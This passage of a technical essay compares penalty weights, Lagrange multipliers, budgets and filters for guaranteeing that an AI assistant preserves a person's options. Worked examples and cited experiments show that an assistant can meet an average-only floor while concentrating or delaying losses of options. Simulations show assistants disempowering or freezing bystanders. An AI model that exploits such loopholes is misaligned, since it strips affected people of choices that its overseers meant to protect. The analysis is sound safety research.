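An assistant that makes many kinds of decisions may therefore need almost no randomness. Suppose it faces 100 equally common kinds. In each, the shortcut earns 10 points and leaves the person 1 bit, while the open action leaves 3 bits. The open action earns 0.1 points less than the shortcut in the first kind, 0.2 less in the second, and so on up to 10 less in the last. Each increase of 0.05 in the weight makes the assistant choose the open action in one more kind of decision, which raises the average by 0.02 bits. At a weight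 between 3.75 and 3.8, the person has exactly 2.5 bits on average, and the assistant never randomizes.

In that example, a well-tuned penalty is as good as a floor. It may be easier to defend because, as Szepesvári points out, people will ask who is accountable when a random draw decides what a customer sees. The remaining problem is finding the penalty's weight.

### Finding the weight

Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small classification task. A program had to sort 400 points into two classes as accurately as possible, while giving the first class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried each of 20 values from 0 to 100 both as a fixed weight and as the step size of a multiplier.

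None of the 20 weights came within one percentage point of the 70% target. The 14 smallest, up to a weight of 1, left the average probability between 50% and 54%, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. With a multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes reached the target. The other five, one of which was zero, were too small for the multiplier to rise far enough before training ended. At the target, accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight, 2.15.

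A suitable weight probably exists. For nearly all the successful step sizes, the multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the weights on the list, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might find a weight that works. But the range of suitable weights seems narrow. In one of the unsuccessful runs, the multiplier had reached 1.63 when training stopped, only 11% below 1.83, but the average probability was only 60%. So the experiment shows only that a good weight is harder to find than a good step size.

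In a second experiment, Ramirez and colleagues counted the training runs needed to tune a penalty weight. The neural network had to recognize handwritten digits while keeping at most half of its connections active. They started with one penalty weight that was too low and one that was too high, then repeatedly tried a value in between.

| Run | Weight | Active connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
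| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search took seven runs to get within one percentage point of 50%. In the earlier work cited, a constrained method needed only one. In the timing test, a run with a multiplier took 1.6% longer than a run with a fixed weight, so the multiplier takes much less time overall if it works the first time.

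The benefit of such precision is less clear. The second run already met the limit, and the later runs only avoided removing more connections than necessary. Ramirez and colleagues say that removing too many hurt performance, but accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96% in all seven runs. In the two-action example, by contrast, exceeding the floor by half a bit reduces the reward by a full point per round.

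The effect of a penalty weight can also depend on the training algorithm. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on a method, popular for training language models, that scores each attempt at a task relative to other attempts in the same group. In one test, where a program had to avoid lava, the team tried nine penalty weights from 0 to 1. When they subtracted the penalty from the reward before comparing attempts, even a weight of 0.01 brought lava visits close to their minimum. When they compared attempts on reward and penalty separately and then combined the results, visits fell more gradually as the weight increased.

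A likely reason is that the standard method divides the differences within a group by their typical size. If all the attempts earn the same task reward and differ only in how much lava they touch, this division cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 1. A designer who put a small fixed weight on a person's options could therefore get a much larger effect than intended.

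### When rewards or options change

A weight that works for one task may fail when the task changes. If all task rewards in the two-action example double, the shortcut earns 20 points and the open action earns 12. The balance point rises from 2 to 4 points per bit, while the floor stays at 2.5 bits.

The table compares a fixed weight of 2.1 with the 2.5-bit floor. In each case, the designer retrains the assistant after the change.

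| Situation | Fixed weight of 2.1 | Floor of 2.5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 bits, 6 points | 2.5 bits, 7 points |
| Task rewards double | 1 bit, 20 points | 2.5 bits, 14 points |
| Open action leaves 16 options | 4 bits, 6 points | 2.5 bits, 8 points |

With a fixed weight, doubling the rewards reduces the person's options from 3 bits to 1, even though the doubling may only be a change of units. Tan and colleagues give this dependence on reward scale as one reason their copilot's penalty was hard to choose. A multiplier adjusts automatically, but it takes longer to reach the right value when rewards are larger.

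The last row of the table shows a case where the person might prefer the fixed weight. The open action now leaves 16 options (4 bits) instead of 8 options. The person gets the whole benefit of this increase with the fixed weight, but with the floor, the assistant needs the open action in only half of the rounds, so the whole benefit goes to the task.

Both methods adapt only if training continues. Suppose the designer freezes the policy, and the open action later leaves 7 options instead of 8. A mix that takes the open action 75% of the time then gives the person 2.36 bits, which is below the floor. A frozen policy trained with a weight of 2.1 always takes the open action and gives 2.81 bits, which is still above the floor only because the policy started well above it. A multiplier that keeps updating in deployment, as in the method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, would raise the share of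 open actions to about 83%.

### Penalizing only the shortfall

Some of these problems disappear if the penalty applies only when the person has too few options. *CSPO* describes penalties of this kind, which are zero whenever the constraint holds. Ramirez and colleagues exclude them from their criticism because they are an established way of solving constrained problems. For an option floor, the simplest version maximizes

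$$J_R(\pi) - \rho\,\max\bigl(0,\; c - J_O(\pi)\bigr)$$

where ρ is a fixed weight. In the two-action example, any ρ above 2 gives exactly the 75% mix. Below the floor, each extra bit costs 2 points of reward and saves ρ points of penalty, so the assistant takes more open actions. Above the floor there is no penalty left to save, so it takes fewer. A weight of 10 works both before and after the rewards double.

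This precision comes from the sharp corner in the penalty at the floor. A smooth penalty, such as ρ/2 times the squared shortfall, leaves a shortfall of 2/ρ bits in the example. The shortfall is 0.5 bits at ρ = 4 and 0.02 bits at ρ = 100, and it approaches zero only as ρ grows without limit. *CSPO* adds that even penalties with a corner are exact only under extra conditions, and that the large weights they often need can make training noisier and the policy too cautious.

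Another difficulty is that the penalty depends on the average score, so a designer cannot simply add it to each round's reward. Penalizing each round's own shortfall is a different rule. Under that rule, the shortcut loses 1.5ρ points every time and the open action loses none, so the assistant switches from always taking the shortcut to always taking the open action when ρ passes 2.67.

### Soft and hard limits on a copilot

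In their work with simulated pilots, Tan and colleagues also compared fixed and adjustable penalties directly. They used three methods to limit how often a copilot overrides the pilot:

- A fixed penalty subtracts a set number of points for every override.
- An adjustable penalty works as a multiplier, with a target for the share of actions that the copilot overrides.
- A hard budget allows a set number of overrides per episode. Once the copilot has used them up, all of the pilot's actions go through unchanged.

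The results come from training 10 copilots for each setting of each method and testing each copilot for 100 episodes. The fixed penalty reached the highest rewards with the fewest overrides. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it came close to the best possible reward while overriding 21% of the pilot's actions. But choosing the penalty required a full understanding of the game's rewards.

The hard budget always stayed within its limit, but usually earned less reward than either penalty for the same share of overrides. It did especially badly in *Lunar Lander* with a pilot that often repeated its previous action. That pilot took many more steps to finish, so the copilot needed a larger budget to help it.

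The adjustable penalty's setting is the easiest to understand, since a target of 0.1 means the pilot doesn't want to lose control more than 10% of the time. Yet the copilot intervened often even when the target was low. Tan and colleagues explain that it intervenes whenever the benefit is greater than the penalty. But a working multiplier keeps raising the penalty until the copilot meets its target, so the multiplier had probably not risen far enough. They also say the method encourages the copilot to intervene when it intervenes less than its target allows. A multiplier that stays at or above zero cannot do this, but their printed update rule has no cutoff at zero.

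These results show that a well-tuned penalty can do better than a badly working multiplier, and that a clear target is of little use if training misses it. In the two-action example, the equivalent of a hard budget would be a cap of 25 shortcuts in every 100 rounds, which would keep the person's average at or above 2.5 bits over each 100 rounds however training had gone. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* tests another hard limit, which replaces an action before it takes effect if a model predicts that it would break the requirement. This gives the designer control over individual steps, but only as far as the model's predictions are right.

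### Stating the requirement openly

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints make designers more accountable. A floor is a stated level that the assistant either meets or misses, so other people can check it and object to it. Lowering the floor visibly weakens the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight can weaken it just as much but looks like routine tuning. Their example is a language model that should never produce unsafe responses. A developer who trains it with a fixed penalty may end up accepting a few unsafe responses for a small gain in helpfulness, without stating that trade-off.

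In the two-action example, lowering the weight from 2.1 to 1.9 looks minor, but it reduces the person's options from 3 bits to 1. To do the same with a floor, the designer would have to lower the floor from 3 bits to 1, and anyone reading the specification would notice.

But accountability comes from stating the level and checking it, which a designer can do with either method. A company could promise users an average of at least 2.5 bits, train its assistant with a fixed weight, and release it only if tests confirm that level. A company that trains with a floor but never tests the finished assistant would be harder to hold to account, especially since multiplier methods can miss their limits.

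### When a penalty is the better choice

Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties are often more natural for preferences and for stand-in measures with no clear threshold. Option scores may well belong in this group, because nobody has established how many bits a person needs and the scores are often rough estimates. In the experiments described earlier, Catenacci Volpi and Polani found a weight easier to set than a threshold. Also, under a floor of 2.5 bits, 2.49 bits fails and 2.51 passes, though the person would hardly notice the difference.

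A floor also doesn't limit how many points the assistant can lose on the task. If the open action in the two-action example lost 10 points instead of earning 6, the assistant would still have to take it 75% of the time and would average −5 points per round. With a fixed weight of 2.1, the assistant gives up at most 2.1 points for each bit. This limit is an advantage if options are one benefit among several, but not if the person is entitled to a minimum.

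Once the floor is met, the assistant won't give up even a little reward to leave the person more options. Suppose the floor is 1 bit and the assistant can choose between the usual shortcut and another action that earns 9.9 points and leaves the person 64 options, or 6 bits. The shortcut already meets the floor and earns 0.1 points more, so the assistant always takes it. Any fixed weight above 0.02 would make it choose the other action, which gives the person five more bits.

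A designer can combine the two methods by adding the person's options to the reward with a small fixed weight and keeping the floor as a constraint. In the original two-action example, a fixed weight of 0.5 lowers the optimal multiplier from 2 to 1.5, and the best policy is still the 75% mix. When the floor isn't binding, the fixed weight still makes the assistant give the person more options if doing so loses little task reward. But it also brings back, in a weaker form, the assistant's reason to steer people away from choices that narrow their options.

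## What a floor met only on average leaves unprotected

An option floor limits only the expected option score, which is an average over the rounds of a task, the chance events that make one run of the task (an episode) differ from another, and the people who use the assistant. The earlier comparison of saved policies showed that the assistant in the two-action example meets the floor of 2.5 bits whether everyone has 2 options in a quarter of rounds or one person in four has 2 options in every round. Both patterns earn 7 points, so no value of the multiplier favors one over the other. Stricter constraints can rule out the second pattern, but many of them reduce the task reward, and a single multiplier can't always enforce them.

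### Losses that come late

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and the assistant takes the open action for 14 rounds and the shortcut forever after. The first 14 rounds carry 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or about 77%, of the total weight, so the option score is

$$3\,(1-0.9^{14}) + 1\cdot 0.9^{14} \approx 2.54 \text{ bits}$$

The policy meets the floor on average, although from the fifteenth round on the person never has more than 2 options. A higher discount factor only delays the loss of options. At 0.99, the assistant has to wait 138 rounds before reducing them.

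In the original example, the assistant has no reason to prefer this plan, because it can earn slightly more by spreading its shortcuts out. It can't do that if shortcuts are irreversible. Suppose the first shortcut is permanent, so every later round also earns 10 points and leaves the person with 1 bit. An assistant that never takes the shortcut earns 6 points per round. If it takes the shortcut after 14 rounds, it earns a discounted average of 6.92 and still meets the floor. If it takes the shortcut immediately with a quarter of people and never with the rest, it earns an average of 7. No policy can earn more under this floor, and every policy that earns 7 permanently narrows somebody's options.

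A floor on the undiscounted long-run average rules out the 14-round plan, because that plan's average eventually falls to 1 bit. But it doesn't prevent temporary losses, however long they last. A person who has 1 bit for the first 10,000 rounds and 3 bits from then on has a long-run average of 3 bits. The guarantee for multipliers that keep updating in deployment also misses such losses, since it covers only the long run.

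From the fifteenth round, the 14-round plan has an option score of 1 bit, so a designer who measures the score again then would notice the delayed loss, though too late if the loss is permanent.

### Losses that fall on a few people

A person's circumstances are part of the starting state, and the expected score averages over starting states. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) saw this effect in a simulated double pendulum task, which they designed so that safety and performance conflict. They trained two standard methods, one of them with a multiplier, under a limit on the average safety cost. Both methods learned to prioritize performance from some starting positions and safety from others. Safety costs met the limit on average but varied widely, even though the environment itself involved no chance. In their tests, PID control made training steadier but gave similar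 final results, because it enforces the same average.

When protecting options lowers the assistant's score more for some people than for others, it can score higher by concentrating the lost options on those people. Suppose half the users have tasks like the two-action example, while for the other half the open action earns 9 points instead of 6. If a single floor applies to the average over all users, the best policy always takes the open action for the second group and takes it half the time for the first. The first group then averages 2 bits and the second 3, and the assistant earns 8.5 points on average.

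The obvious remedy is a separate floor for each group or each person. If both groups must average 2.5 bits, the assistant takes the open action 75% of the time with everyone. This is fairer, but it earns 8.13 points, 0.37 fewer than with one shared floor. Each group also needs its own multiplier, because the balance point is 2 points per bit for the first group and 0.5 for the second. At any single multiplier between those values, the assistant always takes the shortcut with the first group and never with the second.

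The zero-duality-gap result still holds with several floors, each with its own multiplier, as long as some policy exceeds all of them. The practical difficulties are the ones described earlier for several constraints. A floor for each person still applies only to an average over time and chance, so it permits the 14-round plan.

### People the floor leaves out

Separate floors protect only the people the designer has included. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tests what happens to someone else in the same space. In its simulations, three programs acting as a user, a bystander and an assistant share 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal, score a point for reaching it and receive a new one. The assistant learns either to maximize the user's empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal, and neither objective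 includes the bystander.

The researchers estimated the bystander's empowerment three steps ahead throughout each episode. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the average was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. For each level of ability, the table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which this happened.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
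|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives is statistically significant only in the last two rows. The researchers suspect that the goal-pursuing assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them.

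Some of the harm involved no interference. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner where the user's goals never appeared, so the assistant left it there. In another, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode.

These results suggest that a floor covering only the user could leave bystanders with fewer options. Such a floor gives the bystander's options no weight, and once the user is well above it, the multiplier falls to zero and the assistant optimizes only for the task. It then resembles the goal-pursuing assistant, which had the higher rate in every row. The evidence is indirect because neither assistant had a floor. The rates also include any decline relative to a random assistant, so they don't show how many bystanders would fall below a particular minimum.

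The researchers also tried maximizing the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original empowerment-maximizing assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's task reward fell significantly and the bystander's rose. Weighting the two people equally was an arbitrary choice, and using a floor for the bystander instead would mean choosing a minimum that is just as open to dispute. Either way, the assistant needs to know what each bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

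### Limiting trade-offs between people

For a large population, Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's individual power at a given moment into one number. If O_h(s) is the power of person *h* in state *s*, the aggregate is

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi\, O_h(s)}, \qquad \xi > 0$$

Each person contributes a term that shrinks as their power grows, so the people with the least power dominate the sum. With four people and ξ set to 1, the aggregate is 0.5 if each person has 2.5 bits. If three have 3 bits and one has 1, the ordinary average is still 2.5 bits, but the aggregate falls to 0.19. The other three would need about 3.86 bits each to bring it back to 0.5. If the fourth person had 0 bits, no increase in the others' power could do so, because that person's term alone would exceed the original sum.

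The parameter ξ sets how strong this protection is. Heitzig and Potham prove that when one person drops from 1 bit to 0, no gains to *k* other people who started with 1 bit each can make up for it, provided *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, the guarantee holds against gains to one other person, and with ξ = 10, against gains to 1,023. They acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

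If the individual scores are fixed for each state, so is the aggregate, and a designer can put a floor on its expected value with one multiplier. But the assistant can still trade some people's options against others', within the limits set by ξ. Swapping two people's scores at any moment also leaves the aggregate unchanged. If one of the four has 1 bit in each round and the others have 3, the aggregate is 0.19 every round, whether people take turns having 1 bit or the same person always does. Heitzig and Potham's long-term measure gives extra weight to periods when the aggregate is low, but it combines scores across people before combining them across time, so it also gives both cases the same value.

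### Limits on the chance of a shortfall

Instead of constraining the average score, a designer can use a chance constraint, which requires the probability of a shortfall to stay below some level, such as 10%. A stricter alternative constrains the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here means the average score in the worst 10% of cases. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) propose an even stricter rule based on Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the mean and variance of the total cost to bound the probability that the cost exceeds a limit.

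The table applies these rules to the two-action example, treating each round as a separate case.

| Requirement | Most shortcuts allowed | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 2.5 bits | 25% | 7.00 |
| At most a 10% chance of less than 2.5 bits | 10% | 6.40 |
| Average of at least 2.5 bits in the worst 10% of rounds | 2.5% | 6.10 |
| Cantelli bound on the same 10% chance | 0.7% | 6.03 |
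| At least 2.5 bits in every round | 0% | 6.00 |

Any policy that satisfies the Cantelli rule also satisfies the CVaR rule, and any that satisfies the CVaR rule also satisfies the chance constraint. A chance constraint does not measure the size of a shortfall, so a person left with 0 bits counts the same as one left with 2.4.

In principle, a chance constraint needs only one multiplier. The program assigns each case a 1 if the score is too low and a 0 otherwise, so the average is the probability of a shortfall. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains on such a constraint with a primal-dual method, and its analysis covers one or several constraints. If the score is a total over an episode, the state must also include the running total.

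The probability of a shortfall is hard to estimate when shortfalls are rare. With a 1% limit, a batch of 100 episodes contains about one shortfall, and the estimate is typically off by as much as the probability itself. Tangri and Calliess show that estimates of the worst tail become unstable in the same way, whereas a mean and a variance use every episode. Their method, which limits the size of each policy update and has no multiplier, was the only one they tested that reliably met the chance constraint in all three benchmark environments. But it is stricter than the constraint requires, so it excludes some acceptable policies.

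The risk of a shortfall also accumulates over time. If a person has a 0.1% chance of a shortfall in each round, independently, the chance of at least one in 1,000 rounds is 63%. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) sets a minimum on the probability of staying safe throughout, then relaxes the problem into a form with no duality gap. The relaxation preserves the required level of safety for tasks of fixed length, but if the task goes on forever, the guarantee covers only a limited period.

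### Protecting the worst cases

The CVaR rule can also work with a multiplier, but it needs a second adjustable number. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* applies the rule to the scores from all time steps pooled together. For an option floor, it would replace each score O with

$$t - \frac{1}{\beta}\max(0,\; t - O)$$

where β is the share of worst cases and *t* is a threshold that training adjusts. In the two-action example, with β = 0.1 and *t* = 3, the open action still counts as 3 bits but the shortcut counts as −17. A policy can then take the shortcut in at most 2.5% of rounds before the average of these new scores drops below 2.5.

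For a fixed threshold this is an ordinary constraint, so the duality gap is zero under Slater's condition. The threshold must also be right, and the full method is known to be exact only when Slater's condition holds for a range of thresholds around the best one. Whether it is exact otherwise is an open question.

The experiments tested a simple simulated robot on four navigation tasks. When trained with a tail constraint, it incurred no safety costs over the last ten episodes, while a robot trained without constraints incurred between 38 and 207 per episode. The constrained robot's reward was 35%, 38% and 89% lower in three of the tasks, but more than twice as high in the fourth, which involved pushing an object. Because the other robot had no constraint, these figures don't show how much more reward a robot loses under a tail constraint than under a constraint on the average.

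Pooling all the time steps also fails to prevent late losses. With a discount factor of 0.9, the assistant in the two-action example could keep options open for 36 rounds, take the shortcut forever after, and still satisfy the rule.

### A budget in the state

Sootla and colleagues do away with the multiplier. Their method gives each episode a budget for safety costs and makes the remaining budget part of the state. Applied to people's options, it would work like this:

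1. Set the cost of each round to the number of bits by which the person falls short of the maximum. In the two-action example this is 0 for the open action and 2 for the shortcut.
2. Start each 100-round episode with a budget of 50 bits, which corresponds to an average of 2.5 bits per round.
3. After each round, subtract the cost and give the assistant the new balance as an input.
4. Whenever the balance is negative, replace the task reward with a large penalty.

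An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the assistant. If the penalty were infinite and some policy could stay within budget, the best policy would do so in every episode with probability one. The limit would no longer be averaged over episodes or people. In the two-action example, this protection doesn't lower the reward, because the assistant can take exactly 25 shortcuts per episode and still earn the full 7 points. In a task with more chance events, the assistant has to hold some of its budget in reserve.

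Sootla and colleagues compared their method with standard ones over 100 test episodes for each of five training runs. On a pendulum swing-up task, their method stayed within budget in every episode, while the multiplier methods exceeded it in some. On a harder navigation task, their method still went over budget in a few episodes, and its average reward was lower because the robot prioritized safety over the task in a few episodes. The method's penalty is finite in practice, and very large values made results worse, probably for numerical reasons.

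Without the remaining budget as an input, the program that balanced the double pendulum became much too cautious and left part of its budget unused. A program trained with many different starting budgets can work with a new one later, so a designer could tighten the minimum without retraining. But each constraint adds a number to the state, which may slow learning.

A budget still limits only the average over the rounds of one episode, so a person could have all 25 shortcuts in a row. If the costs are discounted, the budget doesn't prevent permanent losses either. With a discount factor of 0.9, the equivalent starting budget is 5 bits, and any unused balance grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per round. After 14 open actions the balance reaches 21.9 bits, which is enough to allow shortcuts forever, because they use a discounted total of only 20 bits. Sootla and colleagues avoid this by not discounting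 safety costs in their experiments.

They also leave open how to prevent violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) addresses this by changing the starting budget as training proceeds. The method has no multiplier; in one version, a proportional-integral controller adjusts the budget instead. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reviews related work, including hardness results for limits that must hold with certainty at every step.

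### A floor in every state

The strictest requirement is that the person's option score never fall below the floor. In the two-action example, this means the assistant must take the open action every time, which earns 6 points. A milder requirement is that the expected future average be at least 2.5 bits from every state the person reaches. This allows the 75% mix, which earns 7 points, but not the 14-round plan, because its future average is 1 bit from the fifteenth round on.

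A designer could try to enforce the strict version with one multiplier by counting violations and requiring the expected count to be zero. The count can't be negative, so an expected count of zero means that violations never happen. But no policy can push the expected count below zero, so Slater's condition fails and, as with the earlier floor of exactly 3 bits, nothing brings a large multiplier back down.

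In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues raised another objection in their work on the augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM). A single multiplier applies the same penalty weight in every state, so the policy tends to be too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. A network can instead give each state its own multiplier, λ(s).

Such networks are even less stable than a single multiplier. Besides spreading overshoots to similar states, they may lose the high multiplier that keeps the policy away from a dangerous state, because that state rarely appears in the training data once the policy learns to avoid it. *BEE* (2026), a method for training robots with human corrections, also uses a multiplier network. It limits the effect of large multipliers by dividing each state's training objective by 1 + λ(s), much as Stooke and colleagues did with a single multiplier.

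ALaM combines two remedies. It adds the quadratic penalty of the augmented Lagrangian, and it changes how the network learns. The usual method adjusts the network's weights in the direction that raises the multiplier where there are violations, but because the weights affect many states at once, the multipliers don't change by the intended amounts. ALaM first calculates the value that each multiplier should have,

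$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda(s) + \rho F(s)\bigr)$$

where F(s) measures future violations starting from state *s* and ρ is the strength of the penalty. It then trains the network to reproduce these targets, as in ordinary supervised learning. If violations remain too large, ρ rises by 1%, up to a maximum of 5.

The proof that ALaM converges to an optimal policy assumes that the return is concave in the policy and violations are convex in it. Returns often aren't concave, as the earlier door example showed. The usual remedy is to use occupancy measures, but Zhang and colleagues found these hard to extend to infinitely many constraints.

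They tested ALaM on eight simulated robot tasks, with five training runs each, against methods that included a single multiplier, PID control and an ordinary multiplier network. ALaM had the best overall combination of reward and safety. The single multiplier and the ordinary network oscillated heavily. PID control reduced the oscillations but often lowered the reward. When they kept the quadratic penalty but trained the network in the usual way, the oscillations increased again, so the supervised targets account for part of the improvement.

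The region of high learned multipliers around an obstacle also grew as the robot sped up, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake. A map of these multipliers could show a designer where protecting a person's options would reduce reward the most. But the tests allowed an expected future cost of 0.1 from each state, to keep the policy from becoming too cautious, and the main results are average costs per episode. These results are good evidence that training was stable, but weaker evidence that every state met its limit.

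### Checking each action

A filter works outside training, like the hard limit in the heating study described earlier. It replaces any action that it predicts would leave the option score too low. It needs no multiplier and, if its predictions are right, protects each person at every step. In the two-action example, it blocks every shortcut, so the reward is 6.

A filter has to look far enough ahead to avoid states where every available action breaks the floor. If it checks only the next step, it may allow an action that leads to one. A filter can also block something the person wants, such as buying a non-refundable ticket for a trip they have already decided on.

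Asking the person first would avoid some of these mistakes. Heitzig and Potham analyze an assistant that can take one of two irreversible actions and must decide how often to ask for confirmation. More questions prevent more errors but delay the goal. If the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and the discount factor for delay is 0.99, the best policy for an assistant that values only the person's present power is to ask once after the initial request. This lowers the chance of carrying out the wrong action from 10% to about 1.2%. The calculation assumes that the person's errors are independent, so it doesn't apply to someone who misunderstands what the action will do.
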